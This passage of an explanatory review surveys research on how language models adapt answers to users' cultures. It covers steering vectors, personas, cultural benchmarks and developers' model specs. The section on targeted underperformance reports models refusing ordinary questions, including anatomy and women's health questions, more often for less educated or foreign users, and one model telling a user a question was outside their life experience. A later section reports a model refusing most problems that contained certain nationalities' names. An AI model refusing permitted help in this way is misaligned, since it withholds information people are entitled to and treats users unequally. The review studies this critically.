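*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* reports such a check on three small open models steered toward the values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The researchers asked each model 1,000 questions from *Global MMLU*, a set of exam questions that annotators labelled as culturally sensitive or culturally agnostic. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the four countries.

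| Steering method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .585 | .734 | .608 |
| Short persona | .587 | .718 | .593 |
| Detailed persona | .598 | .719 | .562 |
| Steering vector | .561 | .707 | .564 |
| Vector and detailed persona | .575 | .700 | .536 |
| The same, with a vector calculated under the persona | .567 | .704 | .530 |

Gemma lost up to 7.8 percentage points and Qwen up to 3.4. Llama's changes were smaller, and some of them could be chance.

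The researchers used equal numbers of culturally agnostic, culturally sensitive and general-knowledge questions but report only one combined score. If Gemma's whole loss came from one group, its accuracy on that group fell by about 23 points. Separate scores would help show what went wrong. The loss is unwelcome whichever group it came from, because nearly all the culturally sensitive questions also have the same correct answer for everyone.

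Changed beliefs about facts probably don't explain most of the loss. The researchers calculated the basic steering vector from everyday dilemmas that named no country, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The detailed personas cover topics such as trust, religion and national pride. Neither the dilemmas nor the personas describe mistakes that Danes or Vietnamese people make in physics. A persona might still lead a model to reproduce such mistakes, and the detailed persona alone lowered Gemma's score by 4.6 points, but the same kind of persona slightly improved Llama's score.

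The researchers checked for general damage by measuring perplexity, which rises as a model's text becomes less predictable. Perplexity stayed near normal at a steering strength of 0.2 and rose at higher strengths. They conclude that a collapse in fluency doesn't explain the lost accuracy. However, the method that hurt Gemma most used a strength below 0.2 only for Mexico (0.15). It used 0.39 for India, 0.48 for Vietnam and 0.54 for Denmark. A model can also reason less well while still writing fluently.

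A modest fall in accuracy can hide a larger disruption. Suppose steering makes a model guess among four options on a fraction d of the questions and leaves its other answers alone. Then

accuracy after = (1 − d) × accuracy before + d/4

Gemma's drop from .608 to .530 gives d = .22, so under this assumption, which the study doesn't test, steering would have disrupted more than a fifth of the answers.

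The wrong answers would be better evidence than the score. If a model is over-adapting, steering it toward Denmark should produce different mistakes from steering it toward Vietnam, and each set should resemble the mistakes people in that country make. If steering damages the model more generally, the mistakes should be much the same for both countries. An average over four countries hides this difference.

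Fine-tuning raises the same problem. *From Surveys to Narratives* trained separate versions of Llama on survey answers from ten cultures and tested them on the original MMLU exam questions. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 45.4% before this training and an average of 42.8% after it. The base model started at 35.1%, and its ten versions ranged from 19.7% (Turkish) to 48.7% (Bengali). The version trained on American answers scored 23.0%. It is hard to see how American survey answers could have taught the model beliefs about subjects like chemistry that would explain this drop.

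After training on short scenarios about local norms, Gemma scored 8.1%, well below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. It was probably failing to give usable answers, and the researchers suspect that it had become worse at following instructions. When they trained it on the scenarios together with survey answers and encyclopedia articles, it scored 64.9%. These swings suggest that fine-tuning puts factual accuracy at risk, but they aren't evidence that the models learned any country's mistakes.

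### Does a national persona change answers about science?

Adding a persona can change a model's accuracy even when the choice of persona makes little difference. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 296 questions about the customs and proverbs of the Igbo people of Nigeria. Each question has one correct answer. They asked the questions with no persona and with ten different personas, such as a professor or a teenage boy from one of two Igbo states.

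Personas raised the average score of one Llama model by 10.4 points. Each persona lowered the score of AfriqueQwen, a model trained on African data, by five or six points. But swapping one state for the other in the persona changed no model's score by more than 0.6 points. If Uzor and colleagues had tested only one persona, they could easily have mistaken the effect of having any persona for the effect of that persona's background. A test of over-adaptation should therefore compare a German persona with both a Filipino persona and no persona.

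*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) made such a comparison by placing a short biography of the user before each question, without asking the model to play that person. It used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The biographies described highly educated men and women from the United States, Iran and China.

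For GPT-4 and Llama 3, the user's country made almost no difference. Claude Opus did significantly worse for the Iranian users on both sets of questions, but it did better for the Chinese users than with no biography. The researchers adapted the biographies from those of real PhD students, so the biographies may have differed in more than nationality.

Education had a more consistent effect. When the biographies described less educated users, accuracy fell in most of the tests for all three countries, including the US. Some of the drop came from refusals. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. It refused to discuss anatomy and women's health with some less educated and foreign users, and told one that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences".

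A woman in rural Bangladesh who asked such a model about bleeding after birth might get no answer, which could be as dangerous as a false one. Evaluators should count refusals separately from false answers because the two need different remedies. A model that refuses needs to give her the answer it would give anyone else, whereas a model that blames spirits has confused a local belief with a medical fact.

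These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave worse answers to non-native English speakers, and worse still when the model had information that they weren't native speakers.

More recent evidence comes from logic problems, where a person's nationality should be irrelevant. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compares scores on problems that use names from seven nationality groups with scores on the same problems using the letters X and Y. For 23 of 29 models, every group's score was within 4.7 points of the score for letters. One small DeepSeek model scored 13 to 34 points lower with names, mostly because it refused more of those problems. It refused 46% of the problems with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese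 names, but when it answered, its accuracy was between 51% and 57% for every group.

History is harder to test because the facts don't always determine who deserves the credit. *Same question, different history* (2026) audits 11 models on 21 disputed inventions, with questions in 12 languages. It examines whether a model is more likely to mention a country's claimant when asked in that country's language, and how often the model presents one claimant as settled and leaves out the rest. A change in emphasis could be harmless, but if a model's answers in two languages name different people as undoubtedly first, at least one answer gives a false account of the dispute.

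### A prompt that merges belief and fact

A persona prompt can unintentionally instruct a model to over-adapt. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) aims to make a model answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Its prompt tells the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person from the country and rely on what that person would consider "natural, correct, and factual". A model that follows this literally should say that the IMF is in Geneva if it predicts that most Germans believe so.

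Manev was mainly interested in facts with more than one valid answer. The chess champion Boris Spassky, for example, was a citizen of the Soviet Union and later of France, and a model may prefer one answer in English and the other in Spanish. Changing that preference does no harm, but the prompt can also change the model's answer where only one is valid.

He also checked whether the persona changed answers about ordinary facts that hadn't needed correcting. For each question, he sampled many answers and measured how far their distribution was from the one the model gives in the target language, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The persona changed this distance by only 0.0034 on average. On a separate set of questions about customs, such as when to have dinner, the same persona raised the share of local answers from 32.7% to 86.0%. This suggests that a persona can change answers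 about customs while leaving most answers about facts unchanged.

Steering vectors did much more damage. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector moved the model's answers on 182 ordinary subjects further from the answers the model gives in Bulgarian, and moved its answers on only 36 closer. This suggests that the vector was probably disrupting the model rather than giving it Bulgarian beliefs.

Neither result rules out over-adaptation. Manev's facts cover topics such as capitals, languages and occupations, and he didn't select for facts that people in one country commonly get wrong. The measure also scores whether answers agree across languages, regardless of whether they are correct. If the model wrongly answers "Geneva" in German, a persona that makes it answer "Geneva" in English counts as an improvement.

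### The cost of answering alike in every language

To prevent such errors, developers can train a model to give the same answer in every language. The model may then under-adapt on questions whose answers should vary, such as which emergency number to call.

Han and colleagues measure both effects with what they call the transfer-localization plane. They test a model before and after a change and plot two numbers:

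- transfer = change in accuracy on universal questions
- localization = change in accuracy on local questions

The vertical axis shows transfer and the horizontal axis shows localization, so the best result is at the top right. A model at the top left has become better at universal questions and worse at local ones. The bottom two corners would help separate over-adaptation from damage. A model at the bottom right gains local answers but loses universal ones, as we would expect from over-adaptation. A model at the bottom left loses both, which suggests general damage.

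The universal questions came from Global MMLU, and the local ones came from BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries. The researchers removed phrases like "in Greece" so that the language of the question was the only cue to the place. They tested the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

They compared four ways of bringing the languages closer together. The mildest form of training used translated conversations. A second also trained the model to represent a sentence and its translation similarly in its middle layers, and a third trained it to carry its English abilities over to the other languages. The fourth method used a steering vector to move the model's activations toward those for English.

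All four methods improved accuracy on the universal questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 points on average, and reduced accuracy on the local ones. The third method gained 1.9 points on universal questions and lost 3.4 on local ones, the largest loss. Training on translated conversations gained 0.9 points on universal questions and lost the least accuracy on local ones.

About 40% of the BLEnD questions included a wrong option associated with the United States or Britain, and all three kinds of training made Gemma choose that option more often. This is better evidence of a cultural shift than a lower score alone. Some of the lost accuracy may still be misleading, because the researchers used Spain's answers to grade questions in Spanish, so a good answer for Mexico could count as wrong.

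### Steering different layers

Han and colleagues then tried to recover the local answers with a second vector, the one they calculate from phrases such as "in Greece". They first added it at layer 20 of 48 in the model that had been trained on translated conversations. Accuracy on local questions rose from 46.9% to 48.1%, so the training had not erased all the local knowledge. Accuracy on universal questions fell from 59.7% to 59.6%.

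The two vectors interfere with each other at that depth because they point in similar directions. In deeper layers they are closer to perpendicular, so moving along one has little effect on the other. In layer-by-layer tests, the English vector worked best at layer 20 and the local vector at layer 28, where it improved local answers without reducing accuracy on universal ones.

Their method, Surgical Steering, therefore adds the English vector at layer 20 and the local vector at layer 28, both with a strength of 2. It adds both vectors on every question, so nobody has to sort the questions while the model is in use. Sorting is still needed beforehand, because the researchers calculated one vector from universal questions and the other from local ones.

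Surgical Steering did better than the English vector alone on both kinds of question. It also improved the models given the two stronger kinds of training, but their local answers were still worse than the original model's with the same steering. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural knowledge is lost for good. That goes further than the evidence, since a different vector or extra training might recover more. The researchers also chose the layers using small samples of questions on a single model, so other models need their own tests.

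### When training for consistency does little harm

A larger comparison found less of a conflict. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on culture-independent questions and tested them on questions whose answers can vary. The most reliable method, direct consistency optimization, makes a model rank the possible answers in the same order in every language. When the researchers trained on all the languages together, this method raised the consistency score by 7 to 20 points on questions like those used in training.

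Qi and colleagues then used GeoMLAMA, a set of 125 questions about matters such as geography, customs and policies. None of the training methods consistently reduced accuracy. For one model, they also separately examined the questions whose answers differ between the two languages. The largest fall in accuracy on these was 1.5 points, in Chinese, and accuracy in Persian rose.

This is weak evidence that the training was harmless. Only 100 questions had different answers in English and Chinese, so the largest loss that Han and colleagues found, 3.4 points, would be three or four questions. In Persian there were 60 such questions, and the model had answered only 16% of them correctly before the training, so its score could not fall far.

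On BLEnD, where the models wrote their own answers, Gemma's accuracy in languages other than English fell by 4.3 points after training on commonsense questions. The other two models hardly changed after the same training. Both studies found losses on questions about everyday life, so they disagree less than they first seem to.

The training material may explain much of the remaining difference. Han and colleagues used translations of general conversations, which can teach a model to give a Greek user the advice an American would get. Qi and colleagues used only questions that should have the same answer everywhere. The two studies also used different models and languages. Training a model toward English answers doesn't seem to be enough by itself, because Qi and colleagues also tested a method that treats the English answer as the preferred one, and it changed accuracy on GeoMLAMA by no more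 than two points.

The training may also have done little harm because it had little effect on other kinds of questions. After being trained to answer simple factual questions consistently, the models were hardly more consistent on exam questions. If developers find a way to extend this consistency to more kinds of questions, they will have to check again whether it spreads to questions about customs.

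Qi and colleagues suggest that models already represent the two kinds of question differently, so training on one kind doesn't affect the other. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish the two kinds using either the words in each question or the model's activations, and the probes succeeded. But with thousands of activations and only 125 questions, a probe can separate almost any two groups. The result is stronger evidence if the probe also correctly classifies questions outside its training data. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may rely on surface differences, such as the style of translation, instead of the model's cultural knowledge.

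Consistency does not guarantee accuracy either. One method trains a model on whichever answer it gives in the most languages, much as a consensus model relies on the majority answer. That answer was correct only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. In another test, a method that alters activations raised one model's consistency by 26.5 points but lowered its accuracy by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing. The model had begun choosing the same option letter for nearly every question.

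## Do models adapt where answers do differ between cultures?

*CultureLens*, a benchmark from Arif and colleagues, tests for under-adaptation with 9,261 everyday scenarios from 75 countries, including the one about the Indonesian host who receives a wrapped present. For each norm in the Cultural Atlas, a language model wrote a situation that doesn't name the country, a true statement of the norm, a false statement that reverses it, and two possible answers.

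Arif and colleagues gave the scenarios to three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B) under eight conditions. The models first chose between the two answers, then gave advice in their own words. Two other language models judged whether this free-text advice fitted the documented norm, and human annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time. The table shows the percentage of free-text answers that fitted the norm.

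| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Relevant value, such as humility | 64.3 | 60.8 | 75.1 |
| True norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and value | 75.9 | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country, value and true norm | 93.2 | 91.8 | 98.1 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

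(The rows with a value cover only the 3,495 scenarios that have one.)

Naming the country raised the share of fitting answers by 14.5 points for Llama and by almost 23 points for each of the other two models. But the models still often adapted too little, and between 25% and 42% of answers didn't fully fit. Without a country, the models did 22 to 26 points better on norms from five English-speaking countries than on the rest. Naming the country reduced that gap to between 7 and 9 points.

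The models did better when choosing an answer than when writing one. With the country named, they picked the right option 75.6%, 83.7% and 87.3% of the time, and Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests overstate how well models behave in open conversation. Lucky guesses may explain much of the difference. With two options per question, the correction for guessing used in consensus models lowers those scores to .51, .67 and .75, close to the free-text scores of .58, .63 and .75. This rough calculation is not a published finding, and it assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks at random.

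### When the prompt misstates the norm

Users and web pages sometimes describe a custom wrongly. When the prompt named the country but gave a false norm, 16% to 43% of free-text answers matched the true norm, fewer than when the prompt gave no cultural information. On the two-option test, the models scored between 29% and 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The models often still had the right answer available when they gave a wrong one. With the false statement present, Llama and Gemma no longer gave about three-quarters of the free-text answers they had got right from the country alone, and Qwen no longer gave about half. To test whether the statement had erased this knowledge or only overridden it, the researchers blocked Llama and Gemma from using the statement while generating their answers. On scenarios the models had answered correctly from the country alone, the share of fitting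 answers rose from 25.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% for Gemma. Qwen's design required overwriting the statement's activations instead, which raised its share from 53.3% to 93.4%. These interventions helped much less, or not at all, on scenarios the models had got wrong from the country alone.

The false norm took effect mainly in the middle of the network. Blocking it in four of Llama's 32 layers had 73% of the effect of blocking it everywhere. The models processed true norms at the same depth, and did little there to compare either kind with their stored information about the country.

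How the prompt presented a false norm strongly affected whether a model accepted it. The next table shows the percentage of answers that still matched the true norm.

| Model | Guide to local customs cited | No source given | Hearsay cited | Norm placed before the country's name | User's doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.5 | 18.0 | 30.5 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| Gemma | 7.5 | 15.2 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 59.5 |
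| Qwen | 5.0 | 48.0 | 86.0 | 80.5 | 91.0 |

Qwen seemed fairly robust to false norms until the prompt cited a guide. This is a problem for systems that search for documents before answering, because an error in a document appears to have a source. Naming the country made Llama and Gemma more likely to accept the false norm and hardly affected Qwen.

How fine-tuning changed this behaviour depended on the training examples. When Arif and colleagues trained the models only on good answers to prompts that named a country, the models learned more about each country's norms but became worse at resisting false ones. Only 4% to 15% of their answers to prompts with a false norm were fitting. Adding examples that corrected a false norm raised that share to 85% to 93%, even for eight countries left out of the training. However, the models also became more likely to dispute true norms. For countries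 included in the training, the share of fitting answers to prompts with a true norm fell from 93% to 95% down to 87% to 90%.

Resisting a user's claim is only desirable if the reference norm is right. CultureLens takes its norms from country profiles, and its annotators checked whether each scenario matched the profile, not whether people in the country agreed with it. The benchmark may therefore score a contested norm as settled. If half of Indonesian hosts now opened presents at once, a user who said so would be describing a real practice, but the benchmark would reward a model for contradicting them. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. Evaluators could survey people in each country and keep only the norms with strong agreement.

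### When the prompt doesn't name the culture

Most users don't state their country, so a model may have to infer it from the language alone. Japanese speakers who are learning English often say that pumpkins are green, as most pumpkins in Japan are. But GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what color pumpkins are, though it answers "green" if the question mentions Japan.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap:

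gap = accuracy in English with the country named − accuracy in the local language with no country named

One study tested seven models on questions with one local and one American option, such as which of two names is more likely where the user lives. GPT-4o's gap ranged from 7 points in Turkish to 15 in Bengali. Aya 8B, a model designed for multilingual use, had a gap of 68 points in Bengali. Adding one local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, reduced the Bengali gap to 28 points for Aya and 6 for GPT-4o.

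Some of GPT-4o's gap may reflect caution. Without cultural context, it refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, though it refused somewhat less often in the local language. The formula gives no credit for a refusal, even though refusing is reasonable when the model can't tell where someone lives.

Veselovsky and colleagues also had models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts. The stories were more alike and more stereotypical when the prompt named a country. A steering vector kept the stories more varied and recovered some of the missing local answers, but it lowered scores on general-knowledge tests.

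Khanuja and colleagues also found that steering can bring out knowledge that prompting alone does not. For one Gemma model, their judges compared the cultural faithfulness of steered stories with that of unsteered stories from prompts that named the country. They preferred the steered stories in 48% of comparisons and the unsteered stories in 24%. Steering helped even when the prompt already named the country. The judges in both studies were language models, so people from those countries might rank the stories differently.

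The gap extends to facts that vary by country, where a wrong answer can have practical consequences. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, on topics such as the legal drinking age, without naming a country. In languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer. Coincidence would explain only 26%, since some countries share an answer with the United States. Models trained to follow requests, a step called instruction tuning, showed a stronger American bias than the same models before this training.

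Some of these answers were still correct. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the correct local answer but added the American one unnecessarily, and in 6.5% it replaced the local answer altogether. A model can also pick the wrong country among those that share a language. In Spanish, the models favoured answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina over those for Honduras and Bolivia, so a Honduran user asking about the law could be given another country's.

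Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested separately whether models recognise a user's culture and whether they act on it. They wrote conversations with clues to the user's country, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac, followed by a question about a picture. If the picture showed a thermometer, for example, a French user should get an answer in Celsius and an American user one in Fahrenheit.

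With one clue, the best model in each family identified the country about 80% of the time, and with two clues it was almost always right. The models chose the right unit less often, even though the prompt asked for an answer suited to the user. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap in the larger models. Smaller models still had trouble, so better instructions may not be enough for them.

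### Language or stated country?

A user's language and stated country can suggest different cultures, as when someone writes in English but says they are from India. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a conflict between a career and parents' wishes. Two language models rated the advice from 1 (favouring the group) to 5 (favouring the individual).

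The stated country generally affected the advice more than the language did. When the country stayed the same, switching from English to the local language moved Claude's advice 0.14 points towards the group and Gemini's 0.14 points towards the individual. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. Both shifts are small, and Gemini's would not be significant after correcting for testing three models. The comparison of language with country is also rough, because the baseline prompts, which were in English and named no country, covered only the United States.

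Jeripity Venkata also reports that the models were 0.76 points more individualist than people in the ten countries. That figure is less reliable because it compares ratings of advice with survey answers to different questions. For example, it compares advice about arranged marriages with a country's attitude to divorce. Even if both use a scale from 1 to 5, a 3 on one may not mean the same as a 3 on the other.

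The study didn't test stronger conflicts, such as a user who writes in Hindi but says they live in Mexico. This user may want Mexican law and Indian wedding etiquette, so a model that always follows the language or always follows the stated location will get one of them wrong.

### The effect of adding culture to every prompt

A developer might try to prevent under-adaptation by telling the model the user's culture in every prompt. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoCoA* with sentences for the model to complete, some with a cultural cue ("A representative Korean dessert drink") and some without ("Alone at home, drinking"). They measured how often a model scored a Western item, such as espresso, above a local one, such as the Korean drink sikhye. Their target was 0% with a cue and 50% without one.

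The table compares two prompts with CoCoA, the researchers' own training method, using averages over ten language settings. One prompt gave the model a persona with the relevant cultural background. The other also told it to think about how that culture differs from Western ones.

| Method | Llama, cue | Llama, no cue | Qwen, cue | Qwen, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.4% | 43.4% | 41.7% | 45.8% |
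| Persona | 36.2% | 40.5% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Persona and comparison | 36.9% | 42.1% | 41.7% | 43.4% |
| CoCoA | 15.2% | 50.3% | 24.9% | 50.7% |

The prompts made almost no difference in sentences with a cue, where Lee and colleagues wanted the models to adapt. In sentences without a cue, the prompts pushed the models only 1 to 3 points further towards local items. Training produced a larger shift. When the researchers trained Llama to prefer local items after a cue, but dropped the part of the training that kept other sentences balanced, it preferred the Western item only 37% of the time in sentences without a cue.

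CoCoA avoids this by training on the same pair of items in both kinds of sentence. It scores each item by how much the sentence raises its log-probability, then calculates

gap = score of the local item − score of the Western item

With a cue, the training rewards a larger gap between the two scores. Without one, it penalises the square of the gap, which pushes the scores together. The model therefore can't succeed by always preferring sikhye or espresso. The method changed scores on five general benchmarks by less than half a point, but Lee and colleagues tested it only on filling in blanks, not on giving advice.

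The 50% target is also open to dispute. The sentences were in local languages, and Veselovsky and colleagues treat language as a cue that a model should follow. A model that tends to complete a Korean sentence about drinking alone at home with Korean drinks does well by their standard but badly by CoCoA's. The persona prompts also told the model that it had a Korean background, so favouring Korean drinks may have been a reasonable response to the instruction.

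### When a person doesn't want to follow the norm

A user may know a custom and still not want to follow it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) presents *PACT*, a benchmark in which a model must choose between a cultural norm and a personal preference. For example, a guest in Japan would rather keep their shoes on, although their host's custom is to take them off. In other versions of a scenario, it is the host who doesn't care about the norm, or neither person does.

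The six main models, most of them small, differed widely. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often, especially when the host shared it. Mistral almost always chose the norm, even when both people preferred to ignore it. Models set a norm aside more often for reasons of health, safety or identity than for convenience. They also gave more freedom to visitors from abroad than to people from the country.

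Models also allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. This could reflect real differences in how strictly people enforce norms, or it could be a stereotype. If it is a stereotype, a user in Seoul may get less support for a personal choice than a user in Sydney with the same problem.

Borah and colleagues also recruited 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each scenario, participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. Asking both questions helps to distinguish people who disagree with a norm from people who don't know it.

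Participants agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country. Outsiders may have agreed more because they shared a simpler picture of the place. An evaluator who asked foreigners about a country's customs could therefore get a clearer answer key than one who asked its own people. But agreement was measured as the share of a group choosing the more popular option, which tends to be higher in small groups by chance, so the comparison is fair only if the groups were of similar size. For example, three people choosing at random between two options will produce an average majority of 75%.

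Models often picked the same option as most people but did not reproduce how divided people were. Llama and GPT chose the norm more often than the participants did, although they had been the most permissive models in the main test. The variation in a model's answers between personas correlated only weakly with disagreement among people on the same scenarios (.24 at best), so it is a poor guide to which norms are contested. Giving a model a participant's country, age and gender improved its match with people's choices in some cases and worsened it in others.

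### When cultural values conflict

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about subjects such as work, family and education. Each dilemma had ten possible answers, one for each regional cluster in GLOBE, a study of values in 62 societies. The answers did not name the cultures they represented. A model choosing at random would pick each cluster 10% of the time.

Every model chose the Nordic answer most often. Its average share was 20.2%, ranging from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The Germanic answer came next with 12.4%, followed by the sub-Saharan African one with 11.5%. Answers for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa each got less than 6%. The order of the options had little effect, and the Nordic answer was the most common in all seven subject areas.

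The prompts didn't say where the user lived, so these results show the models' default preference rather than a failure to adapt. To test whether models adapt, researchers could add the user's country and see whether the model's choice changes. They would still need evidence that people there would give the answer assigned to their region. A language model wrote all ten answers from descriptions of the clusters, and a small team of reviewers checked that each would seem reasonable in its region, but Rahman and Salam didn't ask people from the regions to choose among the answers. If people in Cairo or Warsaw also preferred the Nordic answers, the models' preference might come from how those answers were written, or from values that people in many regions share.

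## When should a cultural cue change the answer?

Developers who offer one model in many countries have to decide in advance which answers a cultural cue may change. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets a plain rule: adapting ChatGPT to a country may affect its language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". ChatGPT could therefore use Bengali and a gentler tone to explain the causes of heavy bleeding after birth, but it would have to give the same causes.

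### The rules developers have written

OpenAI's rule about facts doesn't settle how a model should handle norms. The company also wants localized AI to reflect "cultural norms and values", and advice on when to open a present is neither a matter of tone nor a fact that holds everywhere. The firm limits it sets for every country cover much more serious matters, such as persecution and mass surveillance. Most contested norms are more serious than gift etiquette but less serious than those.

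OpenAI (2025) drew finer distinctions in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The model was to follow the best evidence on factual questions and respect the user's preference when chatting about matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it was generally to describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But if someone asked whether slavery should be legal, it was to say clearly that slavery is wrong.

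A settled local custom doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. A guest in Jakarta who asks about a present wants to know what to do, and a survey of how different cultures view presents wouldn't help much.

The current version, from 29 October 2026, partly fills this gap. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new default on following relevant social norms, and new guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. A model must still decide which norms are relevant. If an Indonesian user is going to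 a party in Chicago, the hosts' customs probably matter more than the user's own.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, with the same firm limits.

OpenAI also has a rule about how explicit a cue must be. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October revision, OpenAI explains that a model may pick up style from hints but should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction. The new version keeps this idea. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Most cultural cues are only hints, such as a British word or the name of a dish. Under this rule, a question in German may get a reply in a German style, but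 the model shouldn't treat the language as a request for a typical German opinion.

A hint can still change the content of an answer by filling in a detail missing from the question. Someone in Athens who asks in Greek for "the emergency number" has left out the country, which the language helps to identify, but hasn't asked for a Greek perspective. Using a cue to work out what the user is asking is much safer than using it to decide what counts as true.

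Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as placing more emphasis on character and virtue. But the two companies want similar behaviour on contested questions. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and generally not volunteer its own opinion when reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should state the answer plainly, even if some people won't welcome it.

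A model still has to distinguish disagreements over contested norms from other disagreements. Germans disagree about where the IMF is based, but not because their values differ. Customs about presents may reflect different values, but a guest who asks about them isn't really raising a moral controversy.

Written rules also leave room for interpretation. OpenAI has called its own Spec "inherently underspecified" and found that when a language model ranks answers by how well they follow it, the results depend on the model used. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent guidance on writing such documents.

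### What people want from AI

Google researchers van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026, *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*) surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. They asked, among other things, whether any aspects of the respondent's culture should never be represented in generative AI tools. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, where there were only 56 respondents. Examples from those who said yes included prayers, religious symbols and traumatic historical events.

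The replies were divided, although the researchers describe the result as "a significant global consensus". No country had a majority for "yes", and "yes" outnumbered "no" only in Cameroon, Italy, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In each country, between 21% and 36% of people weren't sure.

Van Liemt and colleagues propose "cultural configuration files" that would make a model more or less likely to refuse a request depending on the user's location. One setting would apply to everyone in the UAE, where 42% want some aspects of their culture kept out of AI and 33% don't. The researchers warn that national averages can erase minorities and create new stereotypes.

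Refusals can also withhold facts. Some respondents in the United States said AI should never represent slavery, and some in Germany said the same about Hitler. If a model refused to discuss these subjects with Americans or Germans, it would change the balance of facts by country, which OpenAI's rule forbids. But the survey was mostly about how AI depicts a culture, so someone who objects to AI-generated pictures of Hitler may still want accurate answers about him.

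The replies also suggest that a user's country is a crude guide to their culture. When asked to pick the three social identities that matter most to culture, 48% of respondents included religion or tradition and 36% included nationality. One respondent in the UAE gave the pyramids and other Egyptian monuments as an example of something AI should never represent. A model that inferred this person's culture from their location would probably have been wrong.

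### Ways to represent disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to serve people with different values, each suited to a different kind of question: showing the range of reasonable answers, adopting a particular perspective on request, and matching the distribution of answers in a population.

Showing the range of views works best when the people concerned disagree about what is right. For example, a user who asks whether a country should restrict headscarves can learn what each side believes and why. Sorensen and colleagues call this *Overton pluralism*, after the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable. Popularity can't be the only test, because it would make malevolent spirits a reasonable explanation for haemorrhage in Matlab.

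Answering from a named perspective, or *steerable pluralism*, is useful when the user wants to understand or follow a particular group. A student might ask what a Confucian philosopher would argue about duty to parents, and a traveller might ask how a Japanese host would see a late arrival. In both cases, the user specifies whose view the answer should represent. This approach works less well when the user names a country that is divided on the question, as Turkey is over headscarves.

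In *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as people in the population do. Researchers need this when they simulate a survey. It can also help with fiction, since 100 stories about Indonesian birthdays should probably vary as much as Indonesian birthdays do.

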